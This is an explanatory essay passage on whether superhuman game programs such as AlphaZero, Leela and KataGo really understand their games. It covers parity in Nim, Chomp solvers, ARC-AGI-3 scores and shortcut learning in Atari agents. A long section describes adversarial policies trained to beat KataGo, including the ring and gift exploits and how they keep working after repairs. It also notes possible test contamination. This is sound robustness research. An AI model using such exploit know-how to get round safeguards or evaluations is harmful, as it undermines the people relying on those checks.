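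A network can learn parity. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, proved that under certain conditions, showing a network its examples in a suitable order helps. Nim provides something like this order, because every game ends with small, easy positions. Zhou and Riis think the incorrect labels undo the benefit.

They ran two further experiments on five heaps to check that parity was the cause. In one, they replaced the network with a table that stored a separate entry for each position, and kept the rest of the training the same. The table's preferred move was right about 80 per cent of the time, roughly twice as often as the network's. So self-play and search could produce useful training data on this board, but the network failed to generalise from it. The table doesn't generalise at all, and did well only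 because the board has 3,840 positions, few enough to visit in training.

In the other experiment, Zhou and Riis changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The network learned to play this game perfectly within ten rounds. This is weaker evidence about parity than they suggest, because taking one counter is a best move in every position of the new game. The new game would therefore be easier to learn than Nim even if parity were easy to learn.

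### Could the network have represented the rule?

Zhou and Riis call the problem a representational bottleneck, meaning that networks of this kind can't easily express the rule, however they are trained. Riis proves a result like this for networks that have a fixed number of layers, draw their weights from a range that doesn't widen as the board grows, and don't grow exponentially. In such a network, a small, fixed number of inputs is enough to switch on any unit, however many inputs the unit has. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that circuits of this kind can't compute parity for inputs of every length. The result extends to Nim through the heap-of-2 boards, because a network that always chose correctly between taking one counter and taking two would be telling odd from even.

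This proof doesn't explain what happened on seven heaps, because it concerns boards that grow without limit. It also doesn't cover networks that take more steps over a longer input, as an LSTM does. Riis shows that a network reading one heap at a time can compute the nim-sum exactly by keeping a running total. A network like Zhou and Riis's could therefore probably have represented the rule, but it didn't learn it through self-play. That limit is less fundamental, since better training might overcome it.

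Riis also proposes showing the previous board as well as the present one to networks that can't compute the nim-sum. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 3. In binary, 101 becomes 011, so the first two digits change. The player can change the same two digits in another heap by cutting the 4 to 2, which brings the nim-sum back to zero without having to compute it for the whole board.

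Riis tested this on twenty heaps of up to 15 counters, using a million examples with the correct answers. The network given one board stayed near chance. Riis reports in an early version of the paper that the network given two boards reached near-perfect accuracy, and also mentions in the latest version that learning levelled off. Neither version shows that a program could discover the method through self-play.

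Even if one did, the method would make it a champion but not an expert. The method works only when the previous board had a nim-sum of zero, so the player must already have found the winning first move some other way. It also fails on an unfamiliar board with no move history, because there is no change to copy.

### A forced mate that Leela missed

Chess has parity problems too, mostly in endings where the player who has to move loses. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a position composed to imitate a small game like Nim. Its policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning move only 21 per cent, but the search corrected this after three positions. In another position, White could give up the queen and mate on the next move. The policy network rated a knight move higher, but the search found the mate after 15 positions. A program can play well with a network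 that misjudges positions, as long as the search catches the errors in time.

In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela failed to find a forced mate in five for White, beginning with a move to c2, even after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis say that a conventional program, which looks at all the moves it can't rule out, would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

They call this a blind spot in the policy network, but the network gave the winning move a probability of 16.5 per cent, second only to a check on a5. The search would normally try a move with that probability very early. It probably went wrong further along, at a later move to which the network gave a low probability or in a position that the network underrated. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's search scores checkmates exactly, without using the network. If the search had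 followed the line to the end, it would have scored it as a win for White.

A second case fits this explanation. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, gave Leela a composed puzzle and let it examine 60 million positions. Of these, 92.5 per cent followed a capture and 7.4 per cent followed the knight check that starts the solution. Leela examined more than 4 million positions after the right first move and still didn't find the mate.

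The two cases show that a superhuman program can miss a win that an ordinary search would find, so its general strength doesn't guarantee that it will judge a particular position correctly. They don't show how often Leela makes such mistakes. Composers design puzzles to be hard to solve, and Zhou and Riis chose their example because Leela failed.

### Connect Four and Chomp

To measure how often a program errs, researchers need a game in which they can look up the right answers. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a row wins. They used oblong boards for Chomp, where nobody has a simple rule for the winning move. The researchers trained AlphaZero-style programs by self-play, recorded 60 games of each program playing itself,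 and checked the moves against exact solvers. They also tested positions reached by random moves. Then they repeated the training with an extra term that pushed the policy network towards the solver's best moves.

| | Connect Four | Chomp, 9 × 10 | Chomp, 10 × 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play only** | | | |
| Games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Best moves in full games | 78.5% | 60.9% | 47.4% |
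| Best moves in random positions | 58.9% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| **With the solver's help** | | | |
| Games without a mistake | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Best moves in full games | 84.9% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Best moves in random positions | 76.8% | 100% | 82.9% |

The self-taught Connect Four program usually made its first mistake within the first two moves, and the Chomp programs made theirs on the first move. We would expect the drop from 78.5 to 58.9 per cent in Connect Four from a player who knows the usual positions better than the rest. But the 58.9 per cent figure comes from only 56 random positions, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. The solver also counts a move that wins more slowly than necessary as a mistake, although such a move would be perfect play by the standard used for other games here.

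A bigger problem is that the training runs were small, about 14,000 games for Connect Four and 7,000 for Chomp. Kong and colleagues call the play strong, but they report no games against people. Their results show that a program trained by self-play can look strong and still make many errors, but they don't show that a superhuman Connect Four program would make them. Longer training might remove most of them.

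With enough search, a program can reach the best result in some games even though its network hasn't learned perfect play. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes an AlphaZero program for a game that ends in a tie when both sides play perfectly. The program quickly learned to tie against a perfect opponent, but it did considerably worse when the researchers switched off the search and let the network choose the moves. Whether the program had learned the game depends on whether we count the search as part of the player.

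The Connect Four games also show how often self-play mislabels positions. The solver scored 814 positions as lost for the player to move, but that player went on to win 117 of them because the same program was playing the other side and missed the win. Training would have recorded those 117 positions, about one in seven, as won.

The solver's help made much more difference in Chomp than in Connect Four. In the abstract listed by the machine learning conference ICML, Kong and colleagues describe the improved Connect Four program as near-perfect, which is hard to reconcile with 60 games that all contained mistakes. Showing the Chomp networks several recent boards, as Riis had suggested for Nim, did not help. A move in Nim changes one heap, but a bite in Chomp can shorten many rows at once, so there is no simple change to copy.

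The program for the 10 × 11 board comes closest to a trained champion that isn't an expert. It made no mistakes in 60 full games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. The case is uncertain because the program only played itself, and another opponent might have led it into a position it gets wrong. It had also learned from a solver. The 9 × 10 results show the opposite pattern, with mistakes in 26 of the full games and none in the random positions. Random bites shrink a Chomp board quickly, so many of those positions may have been easy.

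To check that everything worked, Kong and colleagues also ran their program on square boards, where it needed no help from the solver. In the games they show, the program played the mirroring strategy that wins on any square bar, first eating everything except the two edges that meet at the poisoned square. A 9 × 9 board can shrink to about 48,600 different shapes, but only 81 are possible after this opening. A player who knows only this strategy can win every game from the starting position without knowing how to play on nearly all the other shapes. The researchers didn't sample positions from the square boards, so we don't know how the program would have done on them. But when the board had one more column, the same training produced a program that got the first move wrong every time.

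### How much of the game can a champion avoid?

A champion, like a weak solution, need not cover positions that its own moves rule out, so whether it has to be an expert depends on how many positions it can rule out. On the heap-of-2 board, one move rules out every position that requires any thought. In five-heap Nim, the opening rules out nine-tenths of the positions.

Zhou and Riis think it plausible, but don't prove, that in some games nobody can be a champion without being an expert. A small change to their own example produces such a game. Suppose that before the game begins, the second player may remove as many of the heaps of 1 as they like. The first player can now face any position that contains the heap of 2. Each of these positions has a winning move, and the first player must be able to find it in all of them to win every game. In the positions without the heap of 2, all moves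 are equivalent. A champion at this game is therefore an expert and can tell odd from even.

The same record of wins can be much stronger evidence in one game than in another. It is strongest when opponents can choose the positions the player faces and have good reason to choose difficult ones. Chess and Go give opponents a good deal of choice, but ordinary opponents use it to look for good moves, not to find gaps in the player's knowledge. A program can therefore beat all of them and still have large gaps, as researchers found when they trained opponents to look for them in KataGo.

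## What do the defeats of superhuman Go programs show?

KataGo, an open-source Go program created by David Wu, works much as AlphaZero does. In 2022 it was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, and no human player could expect to beat it on even terms. That year researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in almost every game, even though this opponent loses to novices.

### Liberties and living groups

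Go players take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, and players call it alive. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both points, but a stone placed in either one would have no liberties of its own. A group is dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board. Capturing dead stones is usually not urgent, so players leave them and move elsewhere.

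### An opponent trained against one program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one particular program, in this case KataGo. The researchers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they couldn't look at its parameters. The adversary's network started out random. It played against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's policy network to predict the reply. Its first opponents were old versions of KataGo that played without search, and the researchers brought in stronger ones as it began to win.

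The first successful adversary relied on the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, but the rules the researchers used for computer play count every stone left on the board as alive. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo got no points for the area containing the stray stones. Most human players would say KataGo had won those games. The trick worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and it stopped working once the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

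They then repeated the training against this corrected version, and the new adversary found a weakness that has nothing to do with passing. Its training took 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's, or about 10 per cent by a later estimate. It also beat KataGo without the correction:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
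| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary ran only 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 128 simulations per move, and ten million take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary partly made up for this by setting traps that closed about eight moves ahead instead of six. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost, each at the last moment when it could still have won, and let KataGo run a billion simulations. It chose a losing move in all five.

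### How the trap works

Wang and colleagues describe one game in detail. KataGo had Black and ran 1,600 simulations per move.

The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent. On move 20 the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. Any good player would consider this group dead. The adversary played most of its other stones near the edges, so KataGo came to dominate the centre. On move 74 the adversary started to surround the KataGo stones that had surrounded its small group. Over about the next hundred moves, those KataGo stones formed a ring around the group, with more of the adversary's stones outside.

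On move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The group inside the ring has few liberties, so KataGo can easily defend by capturing it before the adversary captures the ring.

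### Who can beat whom

One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the adversary convincingly. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the online server KGS and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. Against KataGo it scored 97.3 per cent, which implies a lead of about 620 Elo points. KataGo with 4,096 simulations is rated at about 5,120, so these results alone would put the adversary at about 5,740, on a scale where the best human rating up to 2024 was 3,877. Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat weaker ones. That assumption fails here, because the adversary beats KataGo but loses to a novice whom KataGo would beat.

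People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on KGS at the time, a version of KataGo that someone outside the team had set up. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, and a professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone. So the attack was a plan that a person could understand and adapt to new games, not just a sequence of moves that happened to confuse one network.

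The plan also works on other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a novice-level player should never beat either program. Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same plan, and other people have used it against several more programs.

### Why a ring?

Wu suggests an explanation in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay about the attack. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer, information about a point on the board reaches only the neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a ring, the total can come back to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times and treat a group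 in danger as safe.

A more complicated method would avoid the mistake, but self-play put little pressure on the network to learn one. Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than one game in a thousand. He was more than 70 per cent confident that this account is broadly right.

The essay's author doubted that Wu's explanation was complete, because KataGo correctly judges other groups that have liberties on the inside. Wu answered that this supports his account. If someone edits a position so that the surrounding stones no longer form a ring, but the group inside is still trapped, KataGo usually judges that group correctly. Wang and colleagues made similar edits. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without affecting who was winning or the best moves, but many versions of KataGo rated the two boards very differently.

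### Attempts to repair it

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developers had introduced one of these themselves. Wu picked positions with rings by hand, and from December 2022 a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, started from them. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but new adversaries trained from it won with slightly different rings.

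As another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo partly against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the updated KataGo.

They also replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. If passing information between neighbours were the only cause of the problem, this change should have fixed it. With enough search, the new program was about as strong as the best human players, and it won two of three games against professionals.

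| Program attacked | Attack | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate, by the program's simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
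| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

These shares include the training of any earlier adversary the new one started from, which is why the last figure is so large. The extra training needed to beat the transformer took less computing than training the transformer did.

In the new "gift" attack, which doesn't involve a ring, KataGo plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones, apparently to capture one in return. But that capture would recreate an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, and the adversary uses KataGo's lost turn to revive a dead group. The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

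KataGo's developers added examples of the gift attack and of the latest ring to its training in early 2024. According to the longer version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), the gift adversary then lost all 200 games against the May 2024 network, and the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65 to 3 per cent. But an older adversary, retrained with less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, won most of its games against that network. So KataGo can learn to resist any particular adversary fairly easily, but this gives it little protection against the next one.

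The transformer made the same kind of mistake on a board of only 11 by 11 points. In a position that Black was winning, it estimated White's chance of winning at 80 per cent on average after 512 simulations. When the researchers changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 2 per cent. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the mistake, since a program that plays only against itself may never have to learn a better way to judge rings. They don't rule out that a deeper transformer would do better.

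Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a mixture of the two designs in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). On 24 recorded games with rings, it reduced the attack's estimated chance of success to 24 per cent, from 70 per cent with a convolutional network of the same depth. They trained both networks on human games, so the result may not carry over to a program that learns by self-play.

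Tseng and colleagues did not test any version of KataGo from after May 2024. KataGo's developers have since moved to larger networks and still train it on positions that users find it misjudges, so it may be harder to beat now. But earlier repairs did not stop new attacks from succeeding, which is a reason not to assume that it is.

### Did KataGo know what a living group is?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes its author's earlier certainty that programs like KataGo would reliably learn the concepts of liberties and living groups, because Go has few concepts and these are among the most basic. On this reading, the defeats show that KataGo never had the general concept, only a substitute that gives the same answer in almost every game.

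The pairs of positions that differ by one stone are the best evidence for this. Someone who understands why groups live or die can tell which details matter, and it often doesn't matter whether the surrounding stones join up. The repairs are also evidence, because novices can learn the defence from a short explanation, but KataGo trained on many rings and still lost to slightly different ones.

One reply is that people have blind spots too. Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day had trouble with Thompson's table partly because it broke a rule they trusted. Nobody has looked for a person's blind spots as thoroughly as Wang and colleagues looked for KataGo's. Their adversary could play any number of games against the same frozen opponent. Someone who could train for years against a frozen copy of a human champion might well find a trick that always works.

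We can't rule this out, because we can't do that experiment. But KataGo's mistake was more serious than Berliner's and Day's. They faced ideas that no chess player knew, while KataGo missed a danger that Go players learn to see within months. A human champion would be very unlikely to have a weakness that let a beginner win game after game.

Another reply is that a frozen program can't adapt between games, so its thousand defeats are one mistake repeated a thousand times. A person would have become suspicious after two or three. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, showed this kind of adaptation in July 2026, when he played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* reports that an odd early move by KataGo upset a month of preparation in the first game, which Shin lost. Two days later he followed a standard sequence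 of more than 50 moves without a mistake, then started a fight he had planned to avoid. He won by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He also won the third game.

This reply is right that the number of defeats is weak evidence of how much KataGo knows, but it doesn't explain why the repairs worked so poorly. KataGo wasn't frozen while its developers trained it on rings, and it did learn from them, but what it learned didn't extend far enough.

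A third reply is that a rare flaw is compatible with knowledge. People who know how to add sometimes make mistakes, and KataGo judges groups correctly in almost every game. If Wu's explanation is right, KataGo is like a child who can count the people in a queue but counts some of them twice when they sit at a round table, because the child goes past the starting point. We wouldn't say that the child can't count, but we would suspect that the child had learned a routine without grasping that each person should be counted once.

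I think it's roughly right to say that KataGo knows how to play Go, but with a serious gap. Its treatment of rings is good evidence that it doesn't fully understand what keeps a group alive. We can't learn from the defeats whether its network contains a flawed version of the concept or something quite different, because we would have to look inside the network to find out.

### Superhuman against whom?

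*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* makes a stronger claim in its title, on the grounds that the best programs aren't superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat them. One reader objected that the credit belongs largely to the adversarial program, which used a great deal of computing to find the trick. The author replied that chess players prepare with computers too, and that someone who beat Magnus Carlsen by using a flaw a computer had found in his favourite opening would still have beaten him. That seems right, since Pelrine had to build each ring himself against an opponent that moved differently every time.

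Some Go programs may still be superhuman despite these defeats. Shin said before his match that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and he asked for a head start worth about 18 points. After winning, he told The Korea Times, for *Humans strike back* (2026), that he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that head start. The Go teacher Nate Morse, whom Lantz interviewed for *go lives*, calls KataGo "100% superhuman" and adds that its special settings for handicap games had been turned down for the match.

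The two sides are talking about different opponents. Against people who try to play good Go, KataGo gets better results than Shin does. Against the adversary, Shin would presumably win every game, while KataGo with 4,096 simulations would lose about 97 in 100. Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard that a program can't meet just by doing well on average. Suppose an all-knowing observer can choose when an ordinary player takes over from the program during a game. The program is "human-robust" if no choice of moments would let this player consistently and intentionally do substantially better. KataGo fails, because an amateur who took over early enough would almost always save the ring.

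KataGo isn't even a champion in Zhou and Riis's sense, because each of these defeats began from an ordinary opening position and KataGo chose all its own moves.

A record of wins therefore depends on who the opponents were. If a share q of them know the trick, the program's overall win rate is

$$W = (1 - q)\,w + q\,a$$

where w is its win rate against everyone else and a is its win rate against those who know the trick. Suppose KataGo wins every ordinary game and 3 per cent of the others. If one opponent in a thousand knows the trick, it still wins 99.9 per cent of its games. If half of them know it, it wins 51.5 per cent.

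Between KataGo's release in 2019 and the attack in 2022, q was practically zero. Many professionals practiced and analyzed games with the program, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw. Good players had no reason to give away most of the board to build a ring around a ring, so KataGo's results against them would have been about the same if it had judged every ring correctly.

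## How much practice did the skill take, and does it survive a change in the game?

Novices at Go learn to deal with rings of stones far more easily than KataGo did. When we say someone has a gift for learning games, we usually mean that they need little practice and can still use what they know when the game changes. A player can be superhuman without either ability.

### Forty-four million games

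Silver, Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. It overtook Stockfish after about four hours, or roughly 19 million games. Few grandmasters play more than several thousand serious games in a career. Someone who played ten games a day for forty years would finish about 146,000, and AlphaZero played about 300 times as many.

The gap is wider if we count positions. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training, or about 3.5 trillion in total if its games averaged 100 half-moves. At the rate Gobet's Swiss masters mentioned positions, it would take them 1.4 million years to mention that many.

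But a future grandmaster comes to chess already able to recognise objects, judge distances and guess what other people are planning. Evolution has also supplied a brain that learns quickly, though people haven't played chess for long enough for it to supply any knowledge of the game. Teachers and books then pass on what other players have found out over many centuries. A beginner can learn in an afternoon that it pays to develop the knights early, which must have taken earlier players a great many games to discover.

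AlphaZero had no such teachers. Its designers gave it the rules, a search method, a perfect simulator for trying out moves and a type of network suited to boards. It had to discover for itself everything a pupil gets from a book, so it may be fairer to compare its 44 million games with the whole history of chess than with one player's career. By that comparison, 44 million looks small, because people now finish more games than that each month on the website Lichess.

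To judge which is the better learner, we would need to know how much knowledge and ability each started with, as well as how many games each played.

### Can a programmer buy skill?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that comparing people and programs by their skill at particular games can't measure intelligence, because programmers can buy as much skill as they like. They can pay with training data, as AlphaZero's did, or by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's did. Either way, the program's results don't reveal how well it would cope with something that its training and its programmers hadn't covered. Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a player acquires new skills. For a single task, the central part of his measure is

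$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that goes beyond what the practice examples require. Prior knowledge and experience count only as far as they are relevant to the task. Chollet defines all three in terms of program length, as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The full measure averages over a range of tasks, so a player who learns only Nim scores badly, however quickly they learn it.

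Suppose three people learn to play Nim with three heaps of up to 15 counters. Anna studies twenty positions marked "won" or "lost" and works out the nim-sum. Ben studies the same twenty but has to go through them ten times before he sees it. Carla memorises a list of every position with its answer. With invented numbers, and the whole solution counted as 1, they might score as follows:

| | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Ratio |
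|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Carla | 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

All three now play equally well. Carla scores zero because her list left her nothing to work out, and Ben scores less than Anna because when he fails to absorb a lesson and repeats it, the lesson counts again.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. The measure is also hard to apply, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. Anyone who wants to use it has to substitute something they can count.

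The result also depends on when we start counting. If we start before AlphaZero's training, it had little prior knowledge and went through a vast amount of experience. The finished program already has a great deal of knowledge and can't learn anything more, so the measure suits the training process better.

For the same reason, it can't show whether someone has learned a particular game. Peter Leko mastered the queen against rook endgame in one night and Walter Browne took weeks, but both learned to win it. AlphaZero's 44 million games are evidence that its training was inefficient, but they are no reason to think less of its chess.

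### Games without instructions

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how efficiently people and AI models learn unfamiliar tasks. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes its latest test, a set of 135 small video games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and have at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells them what the actions do or what the goal is. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols such as keys, so players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals.

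The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes, including those spent finding out how the game works. If a typical successful person needs h actions and the player needs a, the score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132 per cent, but the text says 115.) A player who takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one who takes ten times as many would get 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100 per cent overall.

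The foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. The results for the 25 public games in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 first attempts, or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another. The human standard for each level is the median among those who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

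AI models went from almost nothing to full marks in eight months:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
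| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's features also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long records. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose features like these if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't specify the set-up. These scores probably also depend on such features, since the one listed for GPT-6 matches the higher of that model's two scores.

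According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model with these features used fewer actions than the human standard on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they solved. Instead, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules, wrote them down in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan. On this test, the best models now learn from less experience than a typical successful person.

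They don't think less, however. The score counts only actions, and a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. Running GPT-6 Astra cost more than $300 a game, while the foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. Unlike Chollet's measure, the score also doesn't account for prior knowledge, and these models were trained on far more text than anyone could read.

Developers could also train a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the code or which test it was taking. The foundation therefore keeps most of the new games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

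A program can easily get a high score on the public games without learning them. The foundation released one that gets 100 per cent on all of them by replaying moves that people made, much as Thompson's program reads moves from a table. Researchers can also build some of the skill into software around a model. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97 per cent on a version of one public game, up from zero without it, but on another public game it scored zero with or without the software. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that an agent that writes its own search programs cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, typically in 77 per cent of the actions a person needs. Because the agent's makers could study the public games, this is weaker evidence of quick learning than the results on the private ones.

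### A lazy opponent at Pong

Researchers can also test a trained player on a changed version of the game. An early example used Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues trained a program on the ordinary game by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding it for points. Without more training, it did far worse when they moved the paddle up slightly or put an unbreakable wall in the middle of the screen. Their own program, which learned rules about how objects affect one another, did much better. But they gave it the objects instead of making it find them in the picture, and Chollet would count this as prior knowledge.

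A program that gets worse when the game becomes easier is harder to excuse. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced 50 variations on 16 Atari video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used simplified versions of the games to test programs trained on the originals.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer-controlled opponent normally keeps its paddle level with the ball, so a program can play well by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the opponent stands still after each return. This makes it easier to beat, but its paddle no longer shows where the ball is.

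Blüml and colleagues found that agents built with several training methods and network designs did much worse on simpler versions of the games they had trained on, while people did not. The researchers attribute the drops to shortcuts, patterns that happen to work in the training game but have little to do with what the game requires.

The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the researchers stopped the programs from learning before testing them, while people keep learning as they play and have known since infancy how a ball moves. If the altered game had required a new skill, the programs' failure would show little more than that they couldn't learn during the test. But a player who watches the ball doesn't need to learn anything new when the opponent stops moving.

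### Players that adapt

Some game-playing programs learn faster and are less easily disrupted by changes to the game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, a program based on AlphaZero that learns a model of each game and practises inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was slightly above the human reference score. Earlier programs had needed hundreds of times as much play to do as well.

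Other researchers have varied the training. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained a program on a huge range of automatically generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It could then work out unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts, about as quickly as people did, without changing its parameters. KataGo's self-play games varied too, so a single network can play on boards of many sizes and under several sets of rules.

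These programs suggest that AlphaZero and the Atari programs were narrow because they trained on one fixed game, not because of a limit shared by all neural networks. But variety in training mainly protects against the kinds of change that the training included. KataGo, for example, trained on different board sizes but did not learn from this to judge rings.

Programs can also cope with new rules without training. In general game playing, a program receives a formal description of a game and has only a short time to prepare (Rautureau and Piette, *CogniPlay*, 2025). Tree search is useful here because it can work from any set of rules. Given enough time, a full search of queen against rook would play perfectly on a nine-by-nine board once someone changed the board size in its rules.

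A player can cope with a change in the game without having understood much about the original. AlphaZero's search would follow the new rules and correctly recognise the end of the game, although its network would still suggest moves for the old one. If the program still played fairly well, we would have to switch off the search to find out how much of the network's knowledge had carried over.

### Good advice that the player doesn't follow

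Language models can both play a game and explain it, so researchers can compare what the models have learned to say with what they have learned to do. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), Guo, Ju and colleagues had 32 students and four kinds of language-model agent play three games repeatedly. After each game, the agents could store lessons for the next one, but their models' parameters stayed fixed.

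Beginners are tempted into a different bad habit in each game. In Connect Four, they extend the most obvious line. In a small version of Othello, they make the move that flips the most discs, even if it leaves them with few moves later. In CircleCat, the player puts up walls to stop a cat from reaching the edge of the board. Beginners block the cell nearest the cat instead of closing off its escape routes.

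Most of the students grew out of these habits within about a dozen games. In their last three games, all 12 Connect Four players chose the best column more often than in their first three, and all nine CircleCat players were better at cutting off exits. The agents played many more games, but their improvements were irregular and often disappeared.

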